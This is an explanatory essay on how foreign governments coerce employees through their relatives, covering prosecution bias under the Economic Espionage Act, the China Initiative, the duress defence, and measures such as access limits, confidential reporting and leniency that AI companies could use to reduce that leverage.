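In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the American legal scholar Andrew Kim looked for signs of bias in prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. He took a random sample of cases brought between 1997 and 2015, with 187 individual defendants, and judged the defendants' ethnicity from their names.

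People with Chinese names made up 17% of the defendants up to 2008 and 52% from 2009 onward. Of the defendants with Asian names, 22% were never proven guilty of spying or any other serious crime, because a jury acquitted them, prosecutors dropped the case, or they admitted only a minor offence. The figure for defendants with Western names was 11%. Convicted defendants with Chinese names received an average of 25 months in prison, compared with 11 months for those with Western names.

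The growing share of Chinese defendants could reflect more theft, more attention from investigators, or both. The gap in unproven cases is better evidence of bias, since it suggests that prosecutors brought weaker cases against Asian defendants. But the numbers are small, and a defendant whose case fails may still be guilty. Names also don't show citizenship, so the study is about how officials treat an ethnic group, many of whose members are American.

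In November 2018, after Kim's sample ended, the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and related crimes linked to China. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases in late 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others involved academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or jobs. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest.

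The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no decisions based on bias, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. Prosecutors have continued to bring such cases individually, including the one against Linwei Ding.

The initiative frightened many people who had not been charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey reached people partly through an advocacy group, so it may overstate how common these feelings were.

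Such fear can also deprive a company of possible informants. ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), an essay by Yaqiu Wang, lists reasons Chinese researchers move to the United States, including online censorship, corruption in research funding and compulsory classes on "Xi Jinping Thought". People who left for these reasons may be especially willing to report an approach by Chinese officials if they don't expect the report to make them suspects.

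### An earlier ban based on fear of blackmail

Governments have previously excluded a whole group for fear that its members could be coerced. In 1950 a US Senate committee concluded that gay people were unfit for government work, partly because foreign agents could blackmail them. Its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian officer who had died in 1913. Over the following years the government dismissed thousands of employees on these grounds.

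The ban on gay employees gave blackmailers much of their leverage. An official threatened with exposure could not ask for help, because telling his employer would cost him his job. John Vassall was in much the same position in Britain. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from denying clearances solely because of sexual orientation, so an employee could report a threat without automatically ending her career. Coercion had already become rare among known American spies by then, so the espionage figures cannot show how much the change helped.

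The comparison with nationality is imperfect, because no employer can abolish another country's exit bans. But an employer can avoid adding a threat of its own, such as a rule that takes away people's access if they mention family in China.

### Asking about ties instead of passports

American security clearance guidelines are more precise than screening by nationality. Investigators ask whether an applicant's relatives or contacts abroad create a heightened risk of pressure, and they count prompt reporting of foreign contacts in the applicant's favour. These guidelines would flag an American with parents in Shanghai but pass a Chinese-born engineer whose family had emigrated.

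Family abroad is a weak sign of coercion. It is common among people who never spy, and Herbig's count of American spies suggests that it is a poor indicator even among those who do. Asking about relatives also creates a dangerous record. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Many of these files listed relatives and foreign contacts. An AI company that kept a similar list would be storing the information an intelligence officer needs to find leverage over its employees. It would do better to let employees describe their situation in confidence and to write down as little as possible.

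### Why the duress defence rarely helps

American courts accept in principle that threats to relatives can amount to duress, which might excuse an employee who has already handed something over under pressure. In *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984), a Colombian taxi driver had swallowed balloons of cocaine and flown to the United States after a trafficker threatened to have his wife and small child killed. An appeals court ruled that a jury should hear his duress defence. He had evidence that the traffickers were watching him and that the Colombian police were corrupt, and he agreed to an X-ray soon after he landed.

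An engineer in California would usually fail the same test. Threats to her father's pension or passport are not grave enough to count, and even a graver threat would have to be imminent, whereas the pressure on her family may last for years. A court may also decide that she had a reasonable way out because she could call the FBI, even though the FBI cannot protect her father in China. The Supreme Court ruled in *Dixon v. United States* (2006) that the defendant must normally prove duress, which is difficult when the threat was only implied over dinner in Shanghai.

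The timing of a report therefore matters a great deal. If she reports the approach before handing anything over, she has committed no crime and needs no defence. After the first delivery, reporting means confessing to an offence that carries up to ten years in prison, or up to 15 if prosecutors charge economic espionage. Each later delivery makes it harder to argue that she had no chance to stop. Her handler can exploit this by telling her it is already too late to report.

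A judge can take pressure into account when sentencing a coerced insider, but the insider cannot know in advance how much it will count. Under a written US Justice Department policy, companies that promptly disclose their own export-control or sanctions offences can usually expect to avoid prosecution, but the policy does not apply to individuals. China's Counter-Espionage Law does cover people whom a hostile organisation abroad has coerced or tricked into helping it. If they promptly tell the authorities the truth and show remorse, officials may choose not to pursue them. Leniency is not guaranteed, but the published provision gives a frightened person a reason to come forward.

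### Reducing the leverage

Companies and governments can also make threats less effective, whatever country the employee comes from.

| Measure | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits for everyone | One person being able to hand over something valuable alone | They slow research and cannot remove what people remember |
| Travel support | Exit bans, questioning and device searches during visits | Some parents are too ill to travel, or officials will not let them |
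| Confidential reporting | Isolation, and the belief that nobody will help | It fails if people who report lose their jobs |
| Help for relatives | Threats against the family | Companies can do little without governments |
| Lenient treatment | Threats to expose what someone has already done | Some people will invent a story of pressure |

Access limits protect the employee as well as the company. If nobody can copy a model's weights without a colleague's approval, an engineer can truthfully say she can't do it alone, and threatening her achieves less. Shops have used the same idea against robbers. In an experiment at 7-Eleven stores in southern California in the 1970s, some stores kept less cash in the till and made other changes, such as improving visibility from the street. They had about 30% fewer robberies than the comparison stores. The experiment did not test the cash limits separately,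 and an intelligence officer is more patient than a robber, but the result suggests that people make fewer threats when they have less to gain.

A company can take simple steps to support an employee who travels to a risky country. It can lend her an empty laptop, agree with her on whom she will call if officials question her, and pay for her to meet her parents in a third country. It should offer this support to every employee who visits a risky country, so that using it does not single anyone out. If officials impose an exit ban, the company can hire a local lawyer and contact the employee's embassy, but neither is likely to get her out quickly. An embassy can do little for someone visiting a country where she is a citizen.

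The best evidence for confidential reporting comes from aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports. Similar promises have worked for people who broke the law deliberately. In 1993 the Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel before an investigation began, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found patterns in the number of cartels discovered that suggest the policy improved detection and deterrence.

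Pilots and cartel members did not have a parent whom a foreign state could punish, so these results may not fully apply to coerced employees. Still, they suggest that people come forward more readily when they know in advance how they will be treated. A company could promise in writing that nobody will lose pay or employment for reporting an approach, and could pay for a lawyer who represents the employee rather than the company. Only prosecutors can promise not to charge the employee, and they could discourage invented stories by limiting leniency to people who report before they know of an investigation and who disclose everything they took.

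For many foreign employees, the promise of continued employment matters more than the pay. After losing a job, someone on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If a company dismisses her for reporting a threat from officials in her home country, she might have to go back there.

Relatives are the hardest to protect. American law lets the CIA bring in people who are important to national security or intelligence work outside the normal immigration rules, up to a limit of 100 a year that includes their immediate families. But relatives must first be able to leave their home country. In November 2024 China let Ayshem Mamut, the mother of the Uyghur American lawyer Nury Turkel, fly to the United States after years of separation, when it also freed three American prisoners. Turkel had chaired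 a US government commission on religious freedom, and American officials had pressed his case. An engineer whose father has his passport confiscated would have a much weaker claim to their help, so her company should not promise to get him out.
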